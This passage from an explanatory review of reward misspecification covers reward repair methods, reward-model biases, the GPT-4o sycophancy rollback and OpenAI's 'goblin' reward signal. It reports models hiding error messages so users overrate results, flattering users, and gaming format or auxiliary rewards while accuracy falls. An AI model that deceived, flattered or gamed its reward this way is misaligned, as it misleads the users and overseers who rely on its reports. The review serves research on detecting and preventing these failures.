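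The comparison with Residual Reward Models is less conclusive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built their own version of the method, with a different training algorithm and comparisons of much longer trajectories. Their results show that it performs poorly when the proxy doesn't lead to useful behaviour, which Cao and colleagues did not set out to test. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tuned the reward networks, both for learning from scratch and for learning a correction, on comparisons that included trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. Because they did this in both cases, it doesn't obviously favour repair, but a designer with a real task would have no such policy.

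Training new policies on the repaired rewards exposed a further weakness. Lockdown policies improved with longer training, but insulin policies eventually got worse. The researchers advise training a new policy for about as long as the policies used during the repair. The correction seems to hold only for behaviour similar to what the simulated judge compared, and more optimisation moves the policy away from that behaviour. This is a serious limitation for an insulin controller, since its score under the repaired reward could keep rising while the patient's health declined.

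### What each part contributes

PBRR's loss and its choice of comparisons both matter. With the ordinary comparison loss in place of the three-term one, PBRR was less stable and did worse on all four tasks. In the tomato task, it failed the same way the coffee robot did in the example. The reference policy visits only three tomatoes, so the correction raised the reward for those three and the robot stopped looking for others. When the rival methods that also repair the proxy were given the three-term loss, they matched PBRR only in traffic.

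The two penalties matter less consistently. Dropping one of them did no harm in the traffic and tomato tasks. Dropping the penalty on correctly ranked comparisons did the most harm in the lockdown task, and dropping the penalty on preferred trajectories did the most harm in the insulin task. The insulin result is a little surprising, because the penalty on preferred trajectories is meant for proxies that are too generous, while the insulin proxy is too harsh on good treatment because of its cost. The penalty may help there by stopping the correction from overrating the reference policy.

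The reference policy can be very poor. Performance hardly changed when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a randomly initialised one. The proxy reward has to be better than random, though. In the tomato task, PBRR did not recover good performance when the proxy was a random neural network, and the researchers recommend learning from scratch in that case.

In the tomato task, doubling the noise setting for the simulated judge's answers also made the results worse, though raising it by 10% made no difference. When the setting is doubled, a pair the judge used to get right 90% of the time comes out right only 75% of the time.

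### A correct ranking for the wrong reason

The second term of PBRR's loss discourages any change to the scores of two trajectories that the proxy ranks correctly. This assumes that a correct ranking is a sign of correct scores.

That is reasonable when the fault is a loophole, because a trajectory that never goes near the sprinkler gets the right score. It is much less reasonable when a feature has the wrong weight. The coffee robot's reward ranks five random pairs of paths out of six correctly, but almost any two paths differ in their distance from the person, so it gets the size of the difference in reward wrong for nearly all pairs. Under the second term, five-sixths of the comparisons would still count as a reason to leave the reward alone.

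The error can also survive because no comparison ever reveals it. Add a fourth path to the earlier example, with a proxy reward of 2.4 and a true reward of 3.4, the highest of the four. After the first repair, the robot takes the third path, which scores 2.5. The person compares it with the reference policy's wide path and, if she makes no mistake, prefers the third. The proxy had ranked these two correctly from the start, so the reward stays the same and the robot never tries the fourth path. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example, in which PBRR ends up with a policy that is better than the reference policy but not the best possible.

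However, in one extra experiment PBRR did repair a wrong weight like the coffee robot's, and it needed fewer comparisons than learning from scratch. The lockdown proxy in that experiment had every part of the true reward, but its penalty for critical cases was 20 times too small. One likely reason for the success is that both of PBRR's penalties weaken as correctly ranked comparisons accumulate, so the assumption has most influence at the start.

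Weaker penalties wouldn't help with the fourth path, which requires different comparisons. The researchers tried using half of each round to compare the trained policy's trajectories with each other. This made early results worse in the tomato and lockdown tasks and later results worse in the insulin task, but it eventually outperformed the original version on lockdowns. A designer could perhaps start with comparisons against the reference policy and add other comparisons once the obvious faults are gone.

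### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that PBRR's regret, the total true reward lost compared with using the best policy in every round, grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that the true reward of a trajectory is linear in known features. It also applies to a more careful version of the method, which checks whether comparing the trained policy with the reference policy would be informative enough. If not, it considers the policies that could still be the best and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain.

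Finding those policies is not feasible with neural-network rewards, so the version in the main experiments skips the check, and the bound doesn't apply to it. The researchers tested the version with the check on three tiny random tasks with six states each. Regret grew more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, but they had to use a much narrower margin of uncertainty than the theorem requires.

A second theorem, for the version without the check, shows that if two rounds in a row produce the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the person never makes a mistake, compares every trajectory the two policies can produce, and judges each one by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. In the experiments, the answers were noisy and followed total reward instead. The guarantee also means little if the reference policy is random.

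### Marking the bad part of a trajectory

When people compare whole trajectories, the learner has to work out which of several hundred steps made one of them worse. An earlier method, ITERS, lets people point to those steps (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023, *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*). It pauses training at intervals and shows the user the ten trajectories that score highest under the current reward. The user marks any stretch of bad behaviour and explains the mark by naming a feature, an action or a simple rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".

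The program then makes 10,000 copies of each marked stretch, keeping whatever the explanation mentions and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these copies to predict how many times the user has marked a given kind of behaviour. During further training, the system's reward falls by $\lambda$ times the predicted number, so the penalty grows if the user keeps marking the same behaviour.

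| Task | What the proxy leaves out | Average marks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a 5 × 5 grid | A penalty for turning on the spot | 3 |
| Driving on a highway | A penalty for changing lanes | 123 |
| Ordering stock for a shop | The cost of deliveries | 4.3 |

With the best $\lambda$ for each task, the results came close to those of a system trained on the true reward. Highway driving needed far more marks because a car can change lanes too often in many different ways. These numbers are probably optimistic, because all the marking was done by a program that applied a fixed rule every time and gave a matching explanation. Gajcin and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

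Like PBRR, ITERS lowers the reward for bad behaviour that the current reward function encourages, but it has no term to protect the parts of that function that are right. The best $\lambda$ varied from 0.1 to 2 between tasks, and the researchers found it by trial. On the grid, 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, and they attributed this to large penalties discouraging good actions too. Like the earlier mushroom comparisons, the randomised copies can also teach the system to ignore something just because the user didn't mention it.

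### Errors that harm training and errors that help it

A repair doesn't have to remove every error, because some have no effect on what the system learns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors matter for language models trained by policy gradient. Policy gradient methods make an output more likely when it scores above the model's current average. PBRR's experiments also used one of these methods.

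In the simplest case the model gets a single prompt, and training on one output has no side effects on the others. Each output $y$ has a number $z_y$, and raising that number makes the output more likely. Training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its proxy reward and $V$ is the average proxy reward of the model's outputs. An output that the model rarely produces therefore rises slowly, however good it is.

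Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average is −0.62. The best output rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 17 times as fast. The model soon produces little besides the mediocre output, and then it learns very slowly because nearly everything it produces gets the same reward. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, the best output is the only one that rises. (The rewards are from Shang and colleagues' simulations, and the probabilities are for illustration.)

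Their main theorem shows that the time saved by this mistake can be arbitrarily large, provided the best output is rare enough at the start. If the best output starts with probability $p$, training takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most on the order of $p^{-1}$ with the wrong one. The proven speedup is modest as a ratio. When $p$ is one in a million, it is a factor of about three, ignoring constants.

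| Error in the proxy | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful, since the model may learn to produce the bad output |
| A bad output gets a middling score and starts out more likely than the best one | Harmful, since the model can get stuck on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the starting average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best output |
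| An output that the model almost never produces gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre output gets a low score and starts out more likely than the best one | Can help, since the model doesn't get stuck on it |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are nearly right to say that proxies which give too much reward make exactly the harmful errors in this classification, but giving too little reward to the best behaviour is harmful too. When they changed the tomato proxy so that it penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best possible result but needed more comparisons.

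The time limit in the fourth row could matter for repairs. Shang and colleagues guarantee that rare outputs stay unimportant only if their starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. In their simplest case, each extra unit of time divides the threshold by about 22,000. This is a worst-case bound, but it means that an error that made no difference during a repair can start to matter if training continues. This might have happened with the insulin policies, though nobody has tested it.

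Shang and colleagues also tried the idea on real language models. They trained four small models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. Researchers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks outputs correctly. Shang and colleagues changed this measure so that a wrong ranking didn't count as an error if the worse output still scored below the language model's average. The new measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would give the best results. But its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the classification explains only part of what makes a reward useful.

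In another experiment, a model had to follow two instructions at once, with instructions such as starting its answer with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each instruction, and the other gave credit only when the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with half credit but learned both with the stricter reward. When the two instructions were equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases of unequal difficulty where half credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

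Whether an error in the reward helps or harms therefore depends on the model being trained. Lowering the reward for mediocre behaviour may speed up training for one model, but the reward then describes what people want less accurately, and a model that can't yet do better than mediocre would learn less from it.

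## When the feedback carries the same error: language-model reward models

The methods described so far rely on people's feedback being right on average, so that enough of it will eventually expose an error in the reward. This fails if people make the same mistake every time. The problem is most familiar from reward models, neural networks that learn from people's comparisons how to score a language model's answers. If the raters who compare answers favor long, confident, or flattering ones, the reward model learns to give such answers high scores, and more comparisons from the same raters only reinforce those scores.

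Suppose one answer is short and correct, and another is long and contains a mistake. A careful reader would find the short one better by 0.5. The raters also respond to length without noticing it, which adds 0.8 to the long one, so to them it seems better by 0.3. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, they choose the long answer 57% of the time and the short one 43%. With more comparisons, the learner is less likely to get the right answer by luck. The majority favours the short answer about 7% of the time with 101 comparisons, and about once in a million with 1,001.

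The earlier warning signs don't appear either. The reward model predicts the raters' new choices well, so nothing lowers the estimate of β. Testing it on comparisons it didn't train on only measures how well it agrees with the raters, including on their mistakes. Checking how much each feature varies doesn't help, because a feature passes that test whenever people teach it consistently. The correction has to come from information that the raters' choices don't contain.

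### Raters who see only part of what happened

Careful raters can still share an error if they all lack the same information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an assistant that runs commands on a user's computer. The assistant sees everything that happens, but the user sees only a log. She forms a belief about what probably happened and compares two attempts by the reward she expects from each. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. Even with unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns

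$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what really happened, $O(s)$ is what she saw of it, $B$ is her belief about what happened given what she saw, and $G$ is the true total reward. In other words, RLHF learns how good things look to her. This is one case of a wrong model of the person.

In one of their examples, the assistant has to install CUDA, a piece of graphics software, and it can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −5, and not trying 0. Hiding errors lowers the value of either result by 1, because problems become harder to trace. The installation works half the time, and the user believes any success message. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, so an empty log is worth 0.2 × (−6) =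 −1.2 to her.

| What the assistant does | What the log shows | True average value | Average value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | Nothing | 0 | −1.2 |
| Installs, showing errors | Success or an error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs, hiding errors | Success or nothing | −0.5 | 2.4 |

The assistant learns to hide errors, which is the worst of the three options. In this example, showing errors would look better to the user only if she attributed more than 83% of empty logs to a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues simulated their version of the task, and the assistant switched between the two behaviours exactly where their calculation predicted.

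They call this deceptive inflation, in which a system makes people overestimate its results by more than the best system would, and so looks better to them. The other failure is overjustification, in which a system gives up some real value to stop people from underestimating it. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work she has done and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

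In the example of overjustification, the assistant installs the package NumPy, and the normal log reports only errors. Suppose the installation nearly always works and is worth 6 to the user, and a detailed log reduces that value by 2. If she thinks an empty log means success half the time, she values it at 3. She values a detailed log that shows success at 4, so the assistant learns to write one. More trust doesn't solve the problem. If she thinks an empty log means success 90% of the time, she values it at 5.4, and the assistant can guarantee an empty log by installing nothing. In simulations by Lang and colleagues, ordinary RLHF led the assistant to write detailed logs for a suspicious user and to install nothing for a trusting one.

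Their main theorem is that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers a system that isn't truly the best, provided that what people see depends only on what happened. How good a system looks equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The system that RLHF prefers looks better than the best system but has a lower true value. Its average overestimate must therefore be higher than the best system's, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate must be lower, which is overjustification, or both.

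### Recovering the true reward from partly informed raters

If the learner is given what the user believes when she sees each log, it can sometimes infer the true reward from her answers. Her answers reveal the average reward she expects for each possible log. Two rewards that give the same averages produce the same answers, so her answers alone cannot distinguish them.

In the CUDA example, a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant hid errors, so her answers reveal at most an average over the two cases. A reward function that gives a very high value to a successful installation with hidden errors can fit those answers perfectly, so a learner could end up hiding errors even with a perfect model of her beliefs. In the NumPy example, the learner can recover the true reward up to a constant. This is because the total reward must be a sum of rewards for the individual states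 the computer passes through, and apart from that constant, no other such sum would give the same answers.

Lang and colleagues tested this on four variants of the two examples, with a simulated user whose beliefs the learner knew. The learner that accounted for the user's limited view found the best behaviour in three of the four variants, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the user's answers did not determine the reward in that case. They also prove that when the answers do determine it, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred total reward.

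This is encouraging in theory, but nobody has such a list of beliefs for a real user with a log of several thousand lines, and the list would differ between users. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

Showing some raters more information may be simpler. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive, fully informed judgements with many cheap ones. In the earlier example of the short and the long answer, a rater who checked the facts and ignored length would choose the short one 62% of the time, compared with 43% for ordinary raters. About 40 comparisons from this rater would be enough to show that the ordinary raters were wrong, according to the earlier formula for detecting an error. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that its answers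 reflect the information it has.

### Feedback that is biased in a fraction of cases

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to calculate how much biased feedback costs. The feedback is biased in a fraction α of cases, and there are two possible worlds, which differ only in those cases. In the "plus" world, a label there favours the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε. In the "minus" world, it does so with probability ½ − ε. The learner has to work out which world it is in, and γ is the average loss if it acts on the wrong one. Gaikwad's result is that after $n$ queries, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is

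$$\text{loss} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 4\varepsilon\,\text{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

The bound shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, so it rules out a small loss only when there are few queries. It doesn't imply that the learner needs exponentially many queries. If the feedback is biased in 5% of cases and ε is 0.1, then κ is 0.081, and the bound falls to 1% of γ after about 800 queries and to 0.5% after about 170 more.

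A second theorem shows that the learner can solve the problem if something flags the biased cases. The learner ignores the other cases and takes a majority vote of the labels on the flagged ones. With the same figures, bringing the loss down to 1% of γ takes about 4,600 cases, and the learner requests labels for about 230 of them. The minimum for a learner without the flag is 800 cases, which is less than 4,600, so this result doesn't show that the flag reduces the number of cases needed. The same minimum applies with the flag, because the proof of the first theorem also lets the learner look at each case before deciding whether to request a label. The flag does spare raters from labelling the other 95% of cases, but in this model those labels are coin tosses.

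A more basic problem arises when each case has only two possible answers, A and B, as in Gaikwad's proposed simulations. Suppose that in a biased case A is better in the plus world, and the label is A 60% of the time. In the minus world B is better, but the label is correct only 40% of the time, so it is again A 60% of the time. On a literal reading, the two worlds produce identical labels, so no number of queries can distinguish them, and in at least one of them the learner loses at least half of γ forever. Flagging the biased cases doesn't help, because a majority vote gives A in both worlds.

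The vote would work if the label picked A 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other, but then the label would favour the truly better answer in both worlds, and the feedback would be noisy instead of biased. Gaikwad invites revisions, and the paper has placeholders where the simulation graphs should go, so its theorems are weak support for any claim about real feedback. The two identical worlds still usefully illustrate that, to correct a bias, a learner has to know which way the raters err as well as where, and it can't learn that from their labels.

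### Measuring what a reward model rewards

People can supply the direction of the error by deciding which features a reward model should reward and then checking which ones it does. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for a public dataset from Anthropic, in which people chose the more helpful or harmless of two conversations. It contains 160,800 pairs. They had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, mark each conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets. The other 17, which they call spoilers, included eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted

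$$r(t) = a_i + \sum_f b_f\, t_f + \text{error}$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward model's score for conversation $t$, $t_f$ is 1 if the conversation has feature $f$ and 0 if not, and $a_i$ accounts for whatever the two conversations in pair $i$ share. The number $b_f$, which they call the feature imprint, is how much the score rises when the feature is present and the others stay the same.

Training an open-source reward model on this dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where the trained model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. It lowered the imprint of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the intended direction, but the trained model still rewarded eloquence.

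Their other main measure is alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected conversation above the chosen one. It fell from 43% before training to 26% after. They also checked how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice.

| Reward model compared with the human choice | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after training | 48% | 86% |
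| Agreed only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Never agreed | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people least often on the pairs where the reward model never agreed with them. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the human labels are noisy or ambiguous, which seems likely. But the two models could also share a preference that people don't have. A third model would not settle which explanation is right, so someone would have to read the conversations.

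Alignment resistance is measured with the raters' choices as the correct answers, so it can't reveal an error that the raters share. If they all preferred eloquent but nonsensical responses, a reward model that matched their choices would score perfectly. The imprints can reveal such an error, but only because Revel and colleagues decided beforehand that eloquence was not a goal.

A regression also can't show that a feature causes a higher score, since eloquent answers may be better in ways that aren't on the list. Rewriting an answer to change one feature is a more direct test. Revel and colleagues found that making conversations more positive in tone often increased the reward model's disagreement with people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly has a language model replace jargon with plain words or make a vague answer precise. When rewriting vague answers, the language model is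 told to keep roughly the same length, so that a change in score isn't just an effect of length.

These methods test only features that somebody has thought of. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for features inside the reward model. It collects the texts that activate each internal feature and has a language model describe what they have in common. One feature responds to structured calculation and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, filters them by testing altered answers, and arrives at six suspected biases, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and putting numbers on uncertainty.

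The last of these shows why people still have to judge the list, because a figure like "87% confident" is a fault if it is invented but something readers need if it is well founded.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Once a bias has been identified, people can try to remove it from the reward model. *RewardExplainer* used the six biases it suspected to create new training data and fine-tuned three reward models on it. All three did better on two tests of bias and largely kept their general ability on another test. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that five recent reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and also favoured answers in certain positions and in the writing styles of particular language models. Instead of fine-tuning, its method finds a direction in the network's internal activity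 that predicts an unwanted feature and removes the part of the activity that lies along it. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and position.

Testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can miss problems that appear in training, because a language model trained on that reward will write different answers, which may exploit some other bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and the model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the model was trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their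 starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is linear, the features of the original model's answers are normally distributed, and training includes a penalty of strength τ for drifting from that model. Training then shifts the average features by

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\tau}\, \Sigma\, w$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and Σ is the covariance of the features in the original answers. Take just length and confidence, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, neither of which it should, and τ is 1.

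| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −1.25 | +1 |

At first, the pressure for longer, more hedged answers cancels the reward for confidence, which hides the problem with confidence. Setting the weight on length to 0 is the right correction for length, but it leaves the reward for confidence with nothing to cancel it. Making the length weight negative worsens the overconfidence. The weight on confidence is the same in every row, so an audit of the reward model before and after the change would find only an improvement. Lamparth and colleagues haven't shown that their model's overconfidence arose in exactly this way, but the pattern is the same.

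One paper proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature, or from one that overcorrects and lowers the true reward, even if the testers know the true reward for every answer in the set. Among 30 published methods for correcting such biases, the paper found none that reported enough evidence to rule out these two failures, though the methods may have worked.

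Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the results. They prove that testing on answers obtained with the new reward, while tracking other features, can distinguish the three outcomes. This depends on tracking the right features. A team that measured only length and correctness would have noticed the drop in accuracy but not the overconfidence that caused it.

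### How a flattering model passed its tests

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users shows how tests can share an error with the feedback. OpenAI describes the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

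The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard automated tests, and a trial with a small number of users seemed to show that they liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-launch tests didn't check for it. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The trial was very unlikely to catch the fault. OpenAI's user trials include thumbs up and thumbs down as measures, so this one judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback used in its training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the trial. The expert testers were the only check in the process with a different source of information, but their evidence was easy to overrule because it was vague and came from few people.

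The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

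Going back to the old version removed the fault without anyone having to locate it, but it discarded everything else in the update. It also left the cause uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Measuring how much the thumbs signal contributed would require training the model with and without it while keeping the other changes, and OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment.

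Afterwards the company promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a launch over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. The first is an audit by feature, which will catch sycophancy next time. The other two matter more for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

### Tracing one faulty reward signal

A year later OpenAI traced a much less serious fault to a single reward signal. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%.

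The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. The investigators then compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and checked how each reward signal scored them. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

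This is a good way to locate a faulty feature. Both answers respond to the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain the gap in scores. OpenAI also checked each signal separately, so the other signals couldn't mask a fault in one of them. Some doubt remains because an answer that mentions goblins probably differs in other ways too. Comparing two versions of the same answer, one with the goblin and one without, would have been a cleaner test.

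The habit continued for a time after OpenAI removed the reward signal. Training had applied the signal only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI also found many examples with goblins in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and suspects a loop in which one model's answers become training data for the next. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to tell it not to talk about goblins in Codex, the company's coding tool.

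Repairing a reward therefore also means correcting the data that the faulty reward helped produce. If a lab uses a flattering model's answers as examples for the next model, correcting the reward model alone will leave some of the flattery in place. Excessive agreement is also harder to count and filter than mentions of goblins, because no list of words identifies it.

### Paying for form only when the answer is correct

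Some tasks have a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a known answer or whether a program runs. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how an extra reward can undermine even such a check. Suppose a model can't yet solve a set of maths problems, so its designer adds a small reward for putting the answer in the right format. Because the format is easier to learn than the maths, the model learns to present wrong answers in the right format, and its total reward rises while its accuracy stays near zero. The remedy is to reward format only when the answer is correct.

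Verma gives measurements for a similar failure in a model that searches for information to answer questions, though none for the maths example. The model's reward was the sum of five parts. One part, F1, measured how well the answer matched the correct one, from 0 to 1. Another rewarded basing the answer on the retrieved text, and the other three penalised excessive searching, repeated searches and badly formed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the reward rose to about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Doubling the permitted answer length didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

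Changing the weights would not have closed the loophole, because the model could still earn the extra rewards with wrong answers. Verma instead multiplied the extra parts by a factor that depends on correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1) \times (\text{extra rewards} - \text{penalties}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If the extra parts add up to 0.5, a wrong answer earns 0.5 with the simple sum but nothing with the new formula, while a perfect answer earns about 1.37 with the new formula. Because the factor rises gradually, the model also gets some credit for good habits when its answer is nearly right. However, the formula also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a model that is going to fail anyway can search wastefully without losing reward.

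Verma reports that this stopped the model from raising its reward by getting worse. The evidence for how much it helps is mixed. A later run without the factor didn't collapse, although it did worse than the run with it. Two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't been able to reconcile them. The earlier fall of seven points is convincing only if both measurements used exactly the same test.

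The method fails if the model almost never gets an answer right, because the factor is then close to 0 everywhere and the model learns nothing from the extra parts. Verma suggests starting such a model on worked examples or easier problems. The method also needs a correct answer to compare with. A question about whether to leave a job has none, so developers have to rely on better-informed raters and audits of features such as flattery. The two approaches can work together when only part of an answer is checkable. For example, a model that gives medical information could earn credit for a reassuring tone only if its facts are right.

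The checking program can also have errors, and they are as consistent as any rater's. If it compares answers as text, it will mark ½ as wrong when the answer key has 0.5, and the model will learn to write decimals. In one of Verma's evaluations, a length limit cut the model off before it reached its final answer, and the program took a number from the working instead. This made a model that could solve about 90% of the problems look broken. Verma now requires the final answer in a fixed place, has the program reject anything else, and compares numbers by value.
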